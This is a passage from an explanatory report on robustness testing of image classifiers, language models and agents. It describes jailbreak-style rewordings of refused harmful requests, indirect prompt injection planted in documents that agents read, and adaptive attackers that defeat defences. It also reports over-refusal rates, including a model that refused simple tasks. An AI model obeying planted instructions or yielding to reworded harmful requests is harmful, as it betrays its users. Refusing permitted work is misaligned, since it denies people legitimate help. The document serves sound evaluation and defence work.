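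Cinà and colleagues also found versions that crashed because they had faulty starting points or misnumbered the classes. The VFGA attack saved time by stopping early but became much less effective on more complex models. σ-zero, DDN, PDPGD and APGD performed best overall.

A score of 100% means only that no other attack in the pool did better. The benchmark covers gradient-based attacks on image classifiers, so if a model masks its gradients, all the attacks in the pool may fail and still score well.

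*Adversarial Frontiers* uses the same score to build combinations of attacks with a fixed query limit. The procedure starts with no attacks and repeatedly gives more queries to whichever attack improves the score most per query. The researchers used 17 defended models to build combinations with limits of 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries per picture. They then tested the combinations on 13 other models, with 1,000 pictures each. The table compares the largest combination with AutoAttack on those 13 models. A negative difference means the combination found lower robust accuracy than AutoAttack did.

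| Norm | As good or better over the whole curve | As good or better at the standard budget | Average difference at the standard budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 13 of 13 | 10 of 13 | −0.6 points |
| ℓ2 | 12 of 13 | 13 of 13 | −1.5 points |
| ℓ∞ | 10 of 13 | 5 of 13 | +0.2 points |

The results at the standard budget are the more direct comparison, because the researchers had to estimate AutoAttack's curve from ten budgets. At the standard budget, AutoAttack is still slightly better for ℓ∞, but for ℓ2 it can miss a substantial number of failures. On one ImageNet model, robust accuracy was 20.3% under AutoAttack and 15.5% under the new combination.

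The researchers also used AutoAttack for the rankings mentioned under stage three, in which 17 CIFAR-10 defences moved by at least five places as the ℓ2 budget changed. On ImageNet, all ten models moved by at least two places under ℓ∞. Robustness curves can cross, so these changes do not mean that AutoAttack failed. *Adversarial Frontiers* proposes ranking models by the area under the whole curve, but this also hides where each model is strong. A buyer who knows which budgets matter should compare the models at those budgets.

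The query limits can save work when comparing a new defence with an established one. The researchers suggest first testing the new defence with 4,000 queries. If its curve is already below the established defence's 12,000-query curve, they reject it, because more queries could only lower its curve further. But more queries or a better attack could lower the established defence's curve too, so testers might reject the better model if the established defence masks its gradients. The researchers acknowledge that their combinations, which use only white-box gradient attacks, do not faithfully test defences that mask their gradients.

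### Planting examples in the training data

In *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*, Jung and Szyller (2026) propose a different check, which plants examples called canaries in the training data. In their main experiment, they chose 500 CIFAR-10 training images, 1% of the total, that they expected to lie near a decision boundary. They gave each one a wrong label, usually the one a reference model ranked second, and adversarially trained a new network on the altered data.

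The network learned the wrong label for 67.4% of the canaries. Jung and Szyller then attacked these canaries using 20-step PGD with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, and pushed 91.10% of them back to their true class. An ordinary attack with the same budget and number of steps succeeded on only 36.82% of the test pictures that the network classified correctly. Jung and Szyller conclude that the canaries expose failures that standard testing largely misses.

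The two percentages measure different things. An ordinary attack makes the model misclassify a picture it had classified correctly, while the canary attack starts from a wrong answer and restores the right one, which users would hardly regard as a failure. If a picture shows a cat and the model has learned to call it a dog, most of what it has learned about cats pulls the answer back towards "cat".

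The choice of pictures also favours the canaries, because Jung and Szyller looked for ones near a boundary. They tested the effect of this choice on 500 other training pictures from the same classes that kept their correct labels and were estimated to be about as close to a boundary. The network misread 119 of these as the reference model's second choice. PGD restored the right label for 118 of the 119 (99.16%), using smaller perturbations that averaged 2.82/255, against 3.87/255 for the canaries. High recovery therefore doesn't depend on planting wrong labels. Planting mainly increases the number of pictures that start with the wrong answer.

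The denominators differ as well. The 91.10% excludes the canaries whose wrong labels the network never learned. The network learned the wrong label and PGD then reversed it for about 61% of all 500 canaries.

Another of their experiments suggests that recovery partly measures how weakly the network has memorised a false label. They trained networks with one, five or ten copies of each canary. With ten copies, the network learned the wrong label for 60.2% of canaries, up from 25.0% with one. But the share of learned canaries that PGD could recover fell from 65.60% to 35.88%. Under the audit, the network with ten copies would look safer, although it had learned more false labels.

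Some features of the study do make the result more credible. The recovery rate stayed between 88% and 91% when the main experiment was repeated with different random seeds. The canary attack should also have been harder than the ordinary attack, because it had to reach one particular class, while the ordinary attack could reach any wrong label.

A fairer comparison would attack correctly classified pictures that are equally close to a boundary and have never had a wrong label, pushing them away from their true class. This would show how much of the gap comes from choosing vulnerable pictures, but not whether the attack was strong enough, because both original percentages come from 20-step PGD. The audit does find a group of very vulnerable pictures, but a tester can find such a group by measuring boundary distances, without training a new network.

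Canaries may be more useful for checking certificates. Jung and Szyller also tried them on two certified defences, and no attack succeeded within a certified radius. Under randomised smoothing, the average certified radius was 0.061 for canaries and 0.449 for ordinary pictures, so the audit found inputs with very weak guarantees.

### A checklist for reviewers

The checklist below draws mainly on the recommendations of Carlini and colleagues. They warn that an ineffective defence could pass every check on their list, and that some of the strongest defences did not meet all of them. A missing item is therefore a reason to ask for another test. If a result is impossible, such as accuracy that rises with the budget, the attack needs fixing before anyone relies on the score.

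1. **Whole system.** The attack covers everything in the product that affects the answer, including preprocessing and any detector that rejects inputs. The attacker knows how the defence works.
2. **Known weak model.** The same attack software breaks a version of the model without the defence.
3. **Unlimited budget.** Accuracy falls to zero.
4. **Robustness curve.** Accuracy never rises as the budget grows, and the curve continues until it reaches zero.
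5. **One step against many.** The iterative attack finds more failures than the one-step attack.
6. **Direct black-box attacks.** The tester has run one attack that uses the model's scores and one that uses only its labels. These break few, if any, pictures that survived the gradient attack.
7. **Random search.** For about 100 surviving pictures, at least 100,000 random draws each find no failures.
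8. **Convergence.** Doubling the number of steps finds almost no new failures. The tester has tried several step sizes and at least ten random starts.
9. **Randomness.** If the model uses random numbers, the attack averages over them and also succeeds when the tester holds them fixed. The tester has checked how often repeated runs change the answer for an unaltered picture.
10. **Adaptive attack.** The report explains why the defence might stop standard attacks and describes at least one attack designed to get around it. Someone outside the team that built the defence has preferably tried too.
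11. **Worst result for each picture.** A picture counts as robust only if it survives every attack. If one attack breaks pictures 1 to 4 out of ten and another breaks pictures 3 to 7, robust accuracy is 30%, even though the separate results are 60% and 50%.
12. **Reproducibility.** The report lists every attack setting, and a reviewer can obtain the code and the exact model that the team tested.

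## Running the three stages on language models and agents

A tester can put a language model through the same three stages, but measuring changes to the input and scoring the output are harder than with images. No norm measures how far a rewritten prompt has moved from the original meaning. The same prompt can produce different answers on different runs, and an open-ended answer seldom matches a stored label word for word. An agent is a language model that can also use tools such as email or a bank account, so the tester has to judge its actions as well as its text.

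### Checking meaning instead of measuring distance

The number of changed characters measures the distance between two prompts, but it is a poor budget because changing one letter can turn "the drug is now safe" into "the drug is not safe", while a complete rewording can preserve the meaning. Testers therefore choose types of change, such as typing errors or paraphrases, decide how many to make, and check a sample to confirm that the expected answer is still correct.

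*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) accepts a change to a question if it leaves the expected answer the same and removes nothing needed to reach it. A language model judged 100 altered questions for each combination of benchmark and type of change. For the riskiest types, such as deleting small words or running words together, three experts also labelled 35 altered questions per combination. The altered questions kept all the crucial information in 99.8% of the judged cases.

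### Repeating each prompt

A language model usually picks each word partly at random. Setting the temperature, which controls this randomness, to zero removes most of the variation, but users may get a different setting. Testers can instead run every prompt several times and report how often the answers agree.

Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, ran each prompt six times. If c of n runs are right, the chance that k runs drawn from them are all right is

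C(c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. Suppose five of the six runs are right. A single run then has an 83% chance of being right, four runs are certain to include a right answer, and the chance that all four are right is 5/15, or 33%. A report could honestly give any of these figures for the same prompt. Someone who checks the answers and can try again may care about the 100%, but a program that makes payments without supervision needs the 33% to be much higher.

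### Errors by the judge

When another model decides whether an answer is a failure, its mistakes become part of the result. If the true failure rate is p, the judge catches a share s of the failures, and it wrongly flags a share f of the acceptable answers, the measured failure rate is

m = ps + (1 − p)f.

Suppose the true failure rate (p) is 1%, and the judge flags 90% of real failures (s) and 2% of acceptable answers (f). The measured failure rate (m) is then 2.9%, and about two thirds of the recorded failures are false. The tester can estimate s and f by having people label a random sample of answers, then correct the result with p = (m − f)/(s − f). The sample must include answers the judge passed, because otherwise the tester won't find the failures it missed.

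Kelly and colleagues used Gemini 3.1 Pro to grade the answers against a reference, then had Claude Fable 5.2 review only the answers Gemini had marked wrong. Claude flagged about 3% of these as possibly right. This is good evidence that Gemini rarely failed a correct answer, but it doesn't show how often Gemini accepted a wrong one.

Judging whether an answer is harmful is harder than comparing it with a reference. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) used two judge models from different families. The judges gave very similar rates for refusals of harmless prompts but substantially different rates for harmful answers, so the rate that matters most for safety was less certain.

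Google's *Adversarial Testing for Generative AI*, an undated guide, recommends having people check the labels where an automatic classifier is uncertain. This saves work but misses the classifier's confident mistakes, so people should check some of the confident labels too. Google also warns that people may label the same answer differently because of their background or beliefs, and suggests giving them written guidelines. Having two people label part of the sample independently shows how much they disagree.

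Test results can be easier to judge when the system is an agent. If an attacker wants an agent to send money to a certain account, a program can check whether the transfer took place, so nobody has to interpret the agent's explanation.

### Stage one: rewording, reformatting and misspelling

Romanou and colleagues applied four groups of changes to six multiple-choice benchmarks. Word-level changes include typos and extra spaces. Padding puts quotation marks, spaces or blank lines around the prompt. Augmentation adds material such as an emotional phrase or a persona. Paraphrases reword the question. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy three models lost under the worst change in each group, averaged over the benchmarks.

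| Group | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5, minimal reasoning | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word-level changes | 6.5 | 9.3 | 9.4 |
| Padding | 1.9 | 0.8 | 21.6 |
| Augmentation | 1.6 | 4.8 | 14.8 |
| Paraphrases | 0.4 | 5.7 | 0.0 |

Combining changes to the input can do much more damage than a typical single change. Typing errors alone lowered Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy on MMLU, a collection of exam questions, by roughly 2%. On the small model Qwen3-8B, some pairs of changes lowered MMLU accuracy by up to about 45%, and the order of the changes affected the result.

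Average accuracy does not show whether a model always fails the same questions or fails different ones each time the wording changes. Romanou and colleagues separate the two by splitting the variance of the scores, with 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

total variance = variance between questions + average variance within a question.

Suppose model A answers 90 of 100 questions correctly and fails the other ten, however they are worded. Model B answers each question correctly in nine out of ten wordings. Both are 90% accurate with a total variance of 0.09, but A's variance is entirely between questions, while B's comes from different wordings of the same question. For the two commercial models, variance within questions was more than a quarter of the total, and for most of the open models it was about half.

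The team ran each wording only once, so some of this variance may be ordinary randomness, as they acknowledge. A tester can measure this randomness by running the unaltered prompts twice. If 4% of the answers change between those two runs and 7% change after typing errors are added, the errors account for only about 3 percentage points.

The layout of a prompt can matter more than its spelling. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4 scored between 36% and 67% on five legal classification tasks in a standard format with worked examples, while two Claude models scored above 87% on all five. On one task where GPT-5.4 had done badly, a simpler prompt without the examples raised its score to 92.9%, so testing only the standard format would have understated its ability.

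It is unclear whether extra reasoning protects a model from typing errors. In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026), keyboard errors lowered GPT-5.4's accuracy by an average of about 9 points in its standard mode and 14.7 points in its thinking mode. Romanou and colleagues found a small benefit instead, with step-by-step reasoning reducing Claude Opus 4.5's average loss from 2.8 points to 2.4. The GPT-5.4 results come from only 100 questions per task and are noisy. On one task, swapping letters appeared to raise the standard mode's accuracy by 3 points.

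Comparisons between models are fairer if every model gets the same altered prompts. *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (2026) used a language model to write the paraphrases once, then stored them and reused them for all 11 models it compared. Fresh paraphrases for each model could have made one model's test harder than another's.

### Reliability of the newest models

Kelly and colleagues' study covers models released up to November 2026. It uses 544 prompts in 136 families, each with an original and three close variants. A variant might use different names or a different layout, and its right answer may also differ from the original's. Typical tasks are counting mugs in a picture or editing a string of letters. The table gives three scores in percent.

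| Model | One run right | Four runs of one prompt all right | Four runs of all four prompts in a family right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8 | 97.5 | 92.4 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8 | 95.6 | 85.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4 | 91.5 | 73.7 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2 | 87.8 | 63.0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7 | 52.6 | 18.6 |

The last column is a strict measure, because one error in 16 runs fails the whole family. A model that failed 1% of runs at random would pass only 85% of families.

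For GPT-6.2 Astra, the first two columns are almost the same, so it fails nearly the same prompts every time. Repeating a prompt therefore reveals little about this model, and testers learn more by trying variants. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, by contrast, loses 16 points from repetition alone.

A right answer to one prompt was only weak evidence that the model would also get close variants of that prompt right. Gemini 4 Carbon got all four runs right on 93.8% of prompts. If failures within a family of four prompts were unrelated, it would pass 0.938⁴ = 77.4% of families, and it passed 80.5%. Among the 12 best models, most families with a failure had only one failed prompt.

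Part of this pattern may come from how the researchers built the test. They kept a prompt only if at least one earlier model had failed it, and they applied this rule to each variant separately, which favours variants that have some difficulty of their own. In one family, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant. Because of this selection, the scores do not estimate how often these models fail on ordinary easy tasks. People got 90.8% of the original prompts right, so the tasks were not trivial for them either.

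The report should also state how much reasoning the model was allowed to use. Raising this from low to high increased Gemini 4 Carbon's family score from 63.1% to 80.5%. Almost none of the gain came from the vision tasks, where the score rose only from 66.8% to 69.9%.

### Stage two: how refusal changes with the request

A tester can find a refusal boundary by writing requests of increasing harmfulness and seeing where the refusals begin. Gondil (2026), in *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?*, wrote 300 requests on ten sensitive topics at five levels, from clearly safe to clearly harmful, and two paraphrases of each. The study mainly tests whether models can predict their own refusals, but its data also show where those refusals occur.

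Models' refusal rate jumped from 0.3% on the "borderline" requests at level 3 to 57% on the "likely harmful" ones at level 4. A team examining the boundary should therefore write most of its requests between these two levels, where this set has none.

Wording also affected the models' decisions. Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5 made the same decision on every wording for 87% to 89% of requests, and GPT-5.2 did so for 75%. Gondil also concludes that true ambiguity is rare because almost no request had a refusal rate between 40% and 60%, but the design cannot support that conclusion. With three wordings per request, the rate can only be 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%, so hardly any request could have landed in that range. Testing the claim would take ten or more runs per request.

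The definition of a refusal can also change the results. Models often decline part of a request and help with the rest. When Gondil stopped counting these partial refusals as refusals, the measured accuracy of the Claude and GPT models' predictions changed by 15 to 32 points, and GPT-5.2 fell behind Llama 3.1 405B. The tester needs to define a refusal before the test and record partial refusals as a separate category.

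### Matched harmful and harmless requests

Graded requests differ in many ways besides harmfulness. A matched pair keeps the topic the same and changes only what the user wants to do, so the model should refuse one request and answer the other.

*Safety for Whom?* (López-Ávila, García-Ferrero et al., 2026) used 1,539 such pairs to test a policy that forbids political manipulation but allows factual questions about politics. After training on examples of refusals, Qwen3-8B refused 84.8% of forbidden political requests, up from 9.5%. Its rate of unsafe answers on three broader collections of harmful prompts fell from 26.3% to 0.14%.

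The training worked very well on harmful prompts, but it also made the model refuse many harmless ones. On XSTest, a set of 250 harmless prompts that sound dangerous, the refusal rate rose from 2% before the training to 74% afterwards.

Adding matched pairs to the training data worked much better. On the test pairs, refusals of harmless requests fell from 32.9% to 4.2%, while refusals of harmful ones fell only from 91.9% to 87.7%. The model therefore handled both requests correctly in at least 83.6% of pairs, compared with at most 67.1% before. This share of fully correct pairs is a useful summary because a model that refuses everything or answers everything scores zero.

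The team used the same classifier, WildGuard, to select refusals for training and to score refusals in the test, so the model may have learned to produce whatever WildGuard classifies as a refusal. Checking the scores against a second judge or a sample of human labels would show whether this happened.

### Variants of refused prompts

The tester can also start from a prompt the model refuses and look for nearby prompts that it answers. In *Prompt Injection Evaluations*, Heverin (2026) collected 66 prompts that GPT-4.1 refused and 65 that GPT-4o refused, all asking for harmful material such as malicious software. Each prompt got 25 variants, produced by five kinds of change, including giving the model a role, making the request hypothetical and asking for a more abstract answer. Heverin did not adapt the variants to the model's responses, so this is boundary probing rather than an attack search.

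The study has 3,274 runs. GPT-4.1 refused 94.7% of the variants and GPT-4o refused 95.6%. Yet GPT-4.1 supplied some or all of the harmful content at least once for 31.8% of its base prompts, and GPT-4o did so for 27.7% of its base prompts.

If every variant had had the same independent chance of getting through, at least one would have done so for about 74% and 67% of the base prompts. Instead, the models' failures clustered in a minority of prompts, for which about four of the 25 variants got through on average. A tester who tries only one variant of such a prompt will probably see a refusal, but trying ten would expose the weakness more than 80% of the time. Extra variants of the same prompts therefore cannot replace a larger set of prompts. With about 65 prompts per model, the margin of error on the share of prompts with at least one variant that got through is roughly 11 points, so the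 difference between the two models could be due to chance.

Heverin concludes that the kind of material requested matters more than the phrasing. Requests for ransomware text succeeded in 24% of runs on GPT-4.1 and 16% on GPT-4o, while requests for malware code never succeeded. But six and four successes among the 25 variants of a single prompt could produce the same rates, so the difference may reflect the particular prompt used. To compare types of material, a tester needs many base prompts of each type.

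Some of the recorded failures may be acceptable answers, because a request for a high-level description with no working details is milder than the original and answering it may be within policy. Heverin coded the responses by hand and reports no second coder. The study also did not repeat runs, so a prompt that the model refuses nine times in ten could have been refused at first and answered later by chance. Running each original prompt 25 times would show how often the model answers it without any rewording. Both models are well behind current ones, so the study is better evidence for the method than for how often today's models answer requests they first refused.

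### Measuring over-refusal alongside

Over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests, needs its own measurement because the refusal rate on harmful prompts does not predict it. Al Hasan and Biswas tested 21 open models, most of them small and by now old. Across these models, the correlation between over-refusal and harmful compliance was −0.03, or practically zero. Four of the models show how widely the combinations vary:

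| Model | Harmless prompts refused | Harmful prompts answered unsafely |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.80% | 0.16% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.12% | 0.30% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.26% | 29.71% |
| Airavata-7B | 40.70% | 11.70% |

To see how making a model more cautious affects both rates, a developer needs to compare two versions of that model on the same prompts. Comparing models with different training does not show this effect. López-Ávila and colleagues' experiment showed a strong trade-off when a model was made more cautious, but also showed that better training data can reduce it.

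Over-refusal can also occur on tasks unrelated to sensitive topics. In Kelly and colleagues' test of simple tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 refused 1.6% of runs, which lowered its family score from 67.4% to 63.0%.

### Stage three: static and adaptive attacks on agents

Agents are exposed to **indirect prompt injection**, in which an attacker plants instructions in a document or message that the agent reads while doing a user's task, such as paying a bill or summarising messages. The attack succeeds if the agent carries out the planted instructions. Many teams test for this with AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated tasks in areas such as banking and travel. Its built-in attack texts are static, so a defence can score well by recognising their style.

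*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) added an adaptive attacker. A separate language model writes an injection, receives its success rate against the defended agent, and revises it, with six rounds for each target. The attacker has no access to the agent's parameters or the identity of the defence. The paper tested ten defences on five models. The table gives attack success rates for four of the defences on GPT-4o-mini, as a share of all cases where the agent encountered an injection.

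| Defence | How it works | Static attack | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | Classifier that screens what the agent reads | 0.0% | 28.0% |
| DataFilter | Model that removes suspected injections | 12.6% | 33.4% |
| ProtectAI | Classifier that screens what the agent reads | 7.2% | 15.4% |
| DRIFT | Limits the agent to actions that fit the user's request | 2.6% | 6.4% |

PIGuard had a perfect score in the static test but failed in more than a quarter of cases in the adaptive test. On Gemini-2.5-Flash, a more resistant model, its failure rate rose only from 0.0% to 4.6%.

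A low static success rate may also be due to the model rather than the defence. On Claude Haiku 4.5, the static attack succeeded in just 0.3% of cases with no defence, so any defence added to that model would look excellent. Static success rates vary greatly between undefended models. *RAISED* (Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues, 2026) reports rates on AgentDojo of 39.5% for Gemma 4 12B, 11.7% for Nemotron 3 Nano and 5.8% for Qwen3.8-27B. A defence's result therefore needs to appear next to the same model's undefended rate.

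Ma and colleagues required the adaptive attack's injections to differ from all the examples it started with, and against some weak defences the original static text worked better. A real attacker would use whichever works, so the tester should count a case as safe only if it survives both, just as a picture tested under several attacks must survive them all.

The adaptive attack succeeded far more often when the user's request was less specific. With PIGuard installed on GPT-4o-mini, it succeeded in 17.3% of cases when the user spelled out the action and all its details, and in 54.2% when the user left the choice of action to the content, for example by asking the agent to do everything on a to-do list. An average over both kinds of request depends on how many of each the benchmark contains, so a team should weight the two rates by how often its own customers make each kind of request.

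An agent that does nothing cannot be hijacked, so the tester must also measure how many ordinary tasks the agent completes, just as stage two measures over-refusal. PIGuard and ProtectAI reduced the number of completed tasks by a quarter to a half on every model. With DRIFT, Claude Haiku 4.5's share of completed tasks fell from 70.2% to 45.6%. Progent, which restricts the tools an agent can use, offered a better balance between security and task completion. The adaptive attack succeeded against it in 7.7% of cases on GPT-4o-mini, and Progent reduced the share of completed tasks by at most 7 percentage points on any model.

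The gap between static and adaptive results appears in other studies too. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr et al., 2026) showed that strong attackers could defeat many published defences when they had full knowledge of them.

*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares the highest success rates of static and adaptive attacks against each defence. On the small model Qwen3-4B, these maximums averaged 21.7% for static attacks and 41.8% for adaptive ones, a gap of 20.1 points. On Llama 3.1 8B, the gap was 11.5 points.

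These gaps are hard to interpret because the two tests used different cases. The static rates come from 420 cases, while the adaptive rates come from 40 that the team picked because the undefended model was vulnerable to them. Some of the increase could come from this choice of cases. Comparing defences within the 40 cases avoids the problem. The average success rate of six adaptive attacks on Qwen3-4B was 32.1% without a defence and 33.8% with PIGuard, so PIGuard gave no measurable protection. In the static test, PIGuard had reduced the average from 33.3% to 3.3%.

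RETA, He and colleagues' own defence, trains the model to check whether each action follows from the user's request. It lowered the average success rate of the adaptive attacks to 2.9%, and the most successful of the six reached 7.5%. That is a large improvement, but 7.5% is only three of 40 cases, and the 95% upper bound is about 18%. The attacks were also general-purpose searches that learned from the agent's behaviour. None was designed specifically to defeat RETA's reasoning check, although Tramèr and colleagues' work on image defences suggests tailoring attacks to the defence.

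In some of RETA's failures, the model wrote that the injected task was untrustworthy but still carried it out. A judge that read only the model's reasoning might have recorded a successful defence, so the test has to score the model's actions.

### When the attack search finds nothing

Dhouib and colleagues trained models to behave as if an injection were not there. On Gemma 4 12B, this lowered the success rate of static attacks from 39.5% to 1.0%. They then tried PISmith, an adaptive attack that trains a language model to write better injections by rewarding it for each success. For most combinations of model and defence, the reward stayed at zero. They write that a failed optimisation run "is not evidence of adaptive robustness", and they limit their claims to static attacks.

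Their reasoning is sound because this kind of search improves only when an attempt succeeds. If each early attempt has a 1 in 10,000 chance of working, an attacker who makes 1,000 attempts has about a 90% chance of no successes. In that case, the search gets no information about which attempts came close, and its last guesses are no better than its first. Its failure therefore puts no bound on what a better attacker could find. Gradient masking causes the same problem in image classifiers.

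Ma and colleagues' comparison of attacks shows how much the choice of search method matters. They gave four earlier adaptive attacks, including PISmith, the same number of trial runs as their own, AutoDojo. Against DataFilter on GPT-4o-mini, AutoDojo succeeded in 33.4% of cases, the static attack in 12.6%, and the best of the four earlier attacks in 5.7%. A team without AutoDojo might have concluded that DataFilter resists adaptive attacks better than static ones. Against DRIFT, however, one of the earlier attacks did better than AutoDojo.

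As with image attacks, a tester whose search finds nothing should first run it on the same model without the defence. If the search fails there too, the result is not evidence about the defence. If it succeeds, the tester can start the search against the defended model from those successful injections, which makes it more likely to find a first success to learn from. The report should also state how many attempts earned any reward. If none did, it should list adaptive robustness as "not established" and not give a 0% success rate.

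## What each stage covers and what it misses

A model can do well in one stage and badly in another because each stage examines a different part of what can go wrong. Testers call the part they have examined coverage, and they use the word in at least three senses:

- **Coverage of likely inputs** is how well the tests represent what the model will meet in use.
- **Coverage of failure types** is how many of the different ways of going wrong the tests reveal.
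- **Coverage of internal states** is how much of the network's possible internal activity the test inputs produce.

A test set can have good coverage in one sense and poor coverage in others. Ten thousand road pictures from a sunny August represent that month's driving well but don't test how a system handles snow. A thousand successful sticker attacks on stop signs may all exploit the same weakness. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, point out that a set of only edge cases may find many faults while leaving most ordinary cases untested. They recommend mixing ordinary, boundary, corner and adversarial cases.

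### Why random noise misses what an attack finds

Suppose a linear classifier has two classes, so its decision boundary is flat, and a picture lies at an ℓ2 distance of r from that boundary. The tester adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary can change the label, because the rest runs parallel to it. That part is a single Gaussian number with standard deviation σ, however many pixels the picture has. The label changes if the number exceeds r, which happens with probability

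Φ(−r/σ),

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below t.

A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 values. If the smallest perturbation that changes the label has length r = 0.5, and the noise added to each value has standard deviation σ = 0.1, the failure probability is Φ(−5), or about 3 in 10 million. The noise has a typical length of 0.1 × √3,072, or about 5.5, which is 11 times r, but almost all of that length lies in directions that don't change the label. The tester would need about ten million draws on this one picture for a 95% chance of seeing a failure.

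An attacker can change each value in the direction that reduces the right class's lead. If all the weights have the same size m, that lead is r × m × √3,072, and changing every value by ε reduces it by ε × m × 3,072. The label therefore changes once ε exceeds r/√3,072, which is about 0.009, or 2.3/255, well below the usual limit of 8/255.

The noise result also depends steeply on σ, so two teams that test the same classifier with slightly different noise could reach opposite conclusions. Doubling σ to 0.2 raises the failure probability to 0.6%, more than 20,000 times as high, while halving σ to 0.05 lowers the probability to about 1 in 10²³.

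A tester can also use the formula in reverse, to estimate the boundary distance from a failure rate under noise. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a linear model that fails on 1% of noisy copies when σ is 0.1. That model must have a failing input about 0.23 from the original image, although the noisy CIFAR-10 copies are about 5.54 away. The same formula gives the certified radius in randomised smoothing.

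### How far this holds for deep networks

A deep network's boundary curves, so the formula is an approximation. Fawzi and colleagues proved that a similar rule holds if the curvature is small enough. In d dimensions, the distance to the boundary in a random direction is then roughly √d times the shortest distance. If a search can combine m randomly chosen directions, the factor falls to √(d/m).

Fawzi and colleagues checked the second rule on four image networks, using 1,000 pictures for each. With m between 1% and 100% of the dimensions, the measured distances were on average within 10% of the prediction. This is good evidence that the rule holds for searches within a limited set of directions, but weaker evidence that it holds for pure noise, because they took no measurements below 1% of the dimensions and the proof requires a much flatter boundary as m shrinks. For a single random direction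 on CIFAR-10, the boundary's radius of curvature would have to be at least 15,000 times the boundary distance. They judged flatness mainly from two-dimensional slices, since the true curvature is hard to estimate. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise* (Franceschi, 2018) extends the analysis to the kinds of noise testers commonly use and reports accurate predictions for deep image classifiers.

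Ford and colleagues compared random noise with attacks more directly. For each test picture, they found the noise level at which the network misclassified 1% of noisy copies, and used PGD to look for the nearest misclassified input. On several CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks, the distance to that input was, for most pictures, close to what a linear decision boundary would predict from the noise level. The adversarially trained network differed most from this prediction, with its boundary further away than predicted.

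Individual pictures can differ much more. For one picture of a panda, 0.1% of noisy copies were labeled "miniature poodle". The linear formula gave a distance of 0.246 to the nearest image with that label, and an attack found one at 0.189. But another attack found an image labeled "indri", a kind of lemur, at only 0.024. A tester who relied on the poodle errors would have overestimated the distance to the boundary by a factor of ten.

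One of Ford and colleagues' results holds for a boundary of any shape. If a model fails on a share μ of the noisy copies of a picture, with μ below one half, then at least half of those copies lie within −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of a failing input. A flat boundary keeps the copies as far from failure as possible, so any other shape can only bring the failures closer. For example, if a model fails on 1% of noisy copies at σ = 0.1, at least half of the copies lie within 0.23 of a failing input. The guarantee covers only the noisy copies, not the original picture.

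Frequent failures under noise prove that other failures are nearby, but a model can pass a noise test and still have a decision boundary close to its inputs, as the CIFAR-10 network in the opening section did.

Noise tests can expose defences that wrongly pass stage three, attack testing. Ford and colleagues tested several published ImageNet defences that had seemed robust only because they masked their gradients, and none improved accuracy under Gaussian noise. A noise test takes far less work than designing an adaptive attack, so it is a useful early check on a new defence. It can also wrongly flag a defence that works. One adversarially trained network for handwritten digits became more resistant to small attacks but did no better under noise.

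### What models hardened against attacks still get wrong

Adversarial training can also make a network less accurate on some corrupted images. Ford and colleagues compared an ordinary CIFAR-10 network with an adversarially trained one under the most severe loss of contrast. The ordinary network was 85.7% accurate and the adversarially trained one only 55.3%. The adversarially trained network also did much worse in severe fog, as did the three networks that Croce and colleagues tested. Ford's adversarially trained network did better under every kind of blur and on average across all the corruptions, so the average alone would have hidden its weaknesses with low contrast and fog.

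An attack test with a small budget cannot find these failures because the disturbances exceed it. For example, halving a picture's contrast moves a pixel value that is 0.4 above the average by 0.2, more than six times the usual ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, but a person can still easily recognise the picture.

Training on noise can leave the same gaps. Ford and colleagues trained an ImageNet network on pictures with Gaussian noise and compared it with a copy trained without the noise. The accuracies below are percentages averaged over five severities.

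| Corruption | Ordinary training | Training on noise |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 40.3 | 67.5 |
| Defocus blur | 40.3 | 43.4 |
| Fog | 60.0 | 54.0 |
| Contrast | 45.2 | 39.0 |

Even the improvement on noise was fragile. At the highest severity, the noise-trained network was 57% accurate when the team added the noise in memory, but 10% accurate on the benchmark's published copies, which had also been JPEG-compressed. The compression changed the images in ways people could hardly see.

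A model that resists perturbations in one norm may not resist them in another, because the sets of allowed changes only partly overlap. Ford and colleagues cite work by Sharma and Chen, who used ℓ1-norm attacks to break one of Mądry's adversarially trained models. Those perturbations were somewhat larger than the ones the model had trained on, so the case shows a limit of the perturbation size used in training as well as of the norm.

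### Finding different types of failure

An untargeted attack usually stops at the first wrong label, so it may find the same easy weakness in every picture. Random perturbation can reveal more types of weakness, but only if the tester has thought of the right perturbations. Neither method shows why the model failed.

Chen, Weissl and Stocco (2026), in *Feature-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Models*, built a tool called Detect to look for causes. It uses an image generator whose internal settings each control roughly one visible feature. For a classifier that decides whether a person wears glasses, Detect works as follows:

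1. Generate a face and record the classifier's score for "glasses".
2. Find the settings that affect this score most.
3. Change one of them at a time and keep those that shift the score by more than a chosen threshold.
4. Ask a vision-language model which visible feature each change altered, and whether that feature matters to the task.
5. If the feature is irrelevant, such as the eyebrows, record a dependence on a misleading cue. If it is relevant, such as the glasses themselves, adjust it until the label changes and check whether the new label is right.

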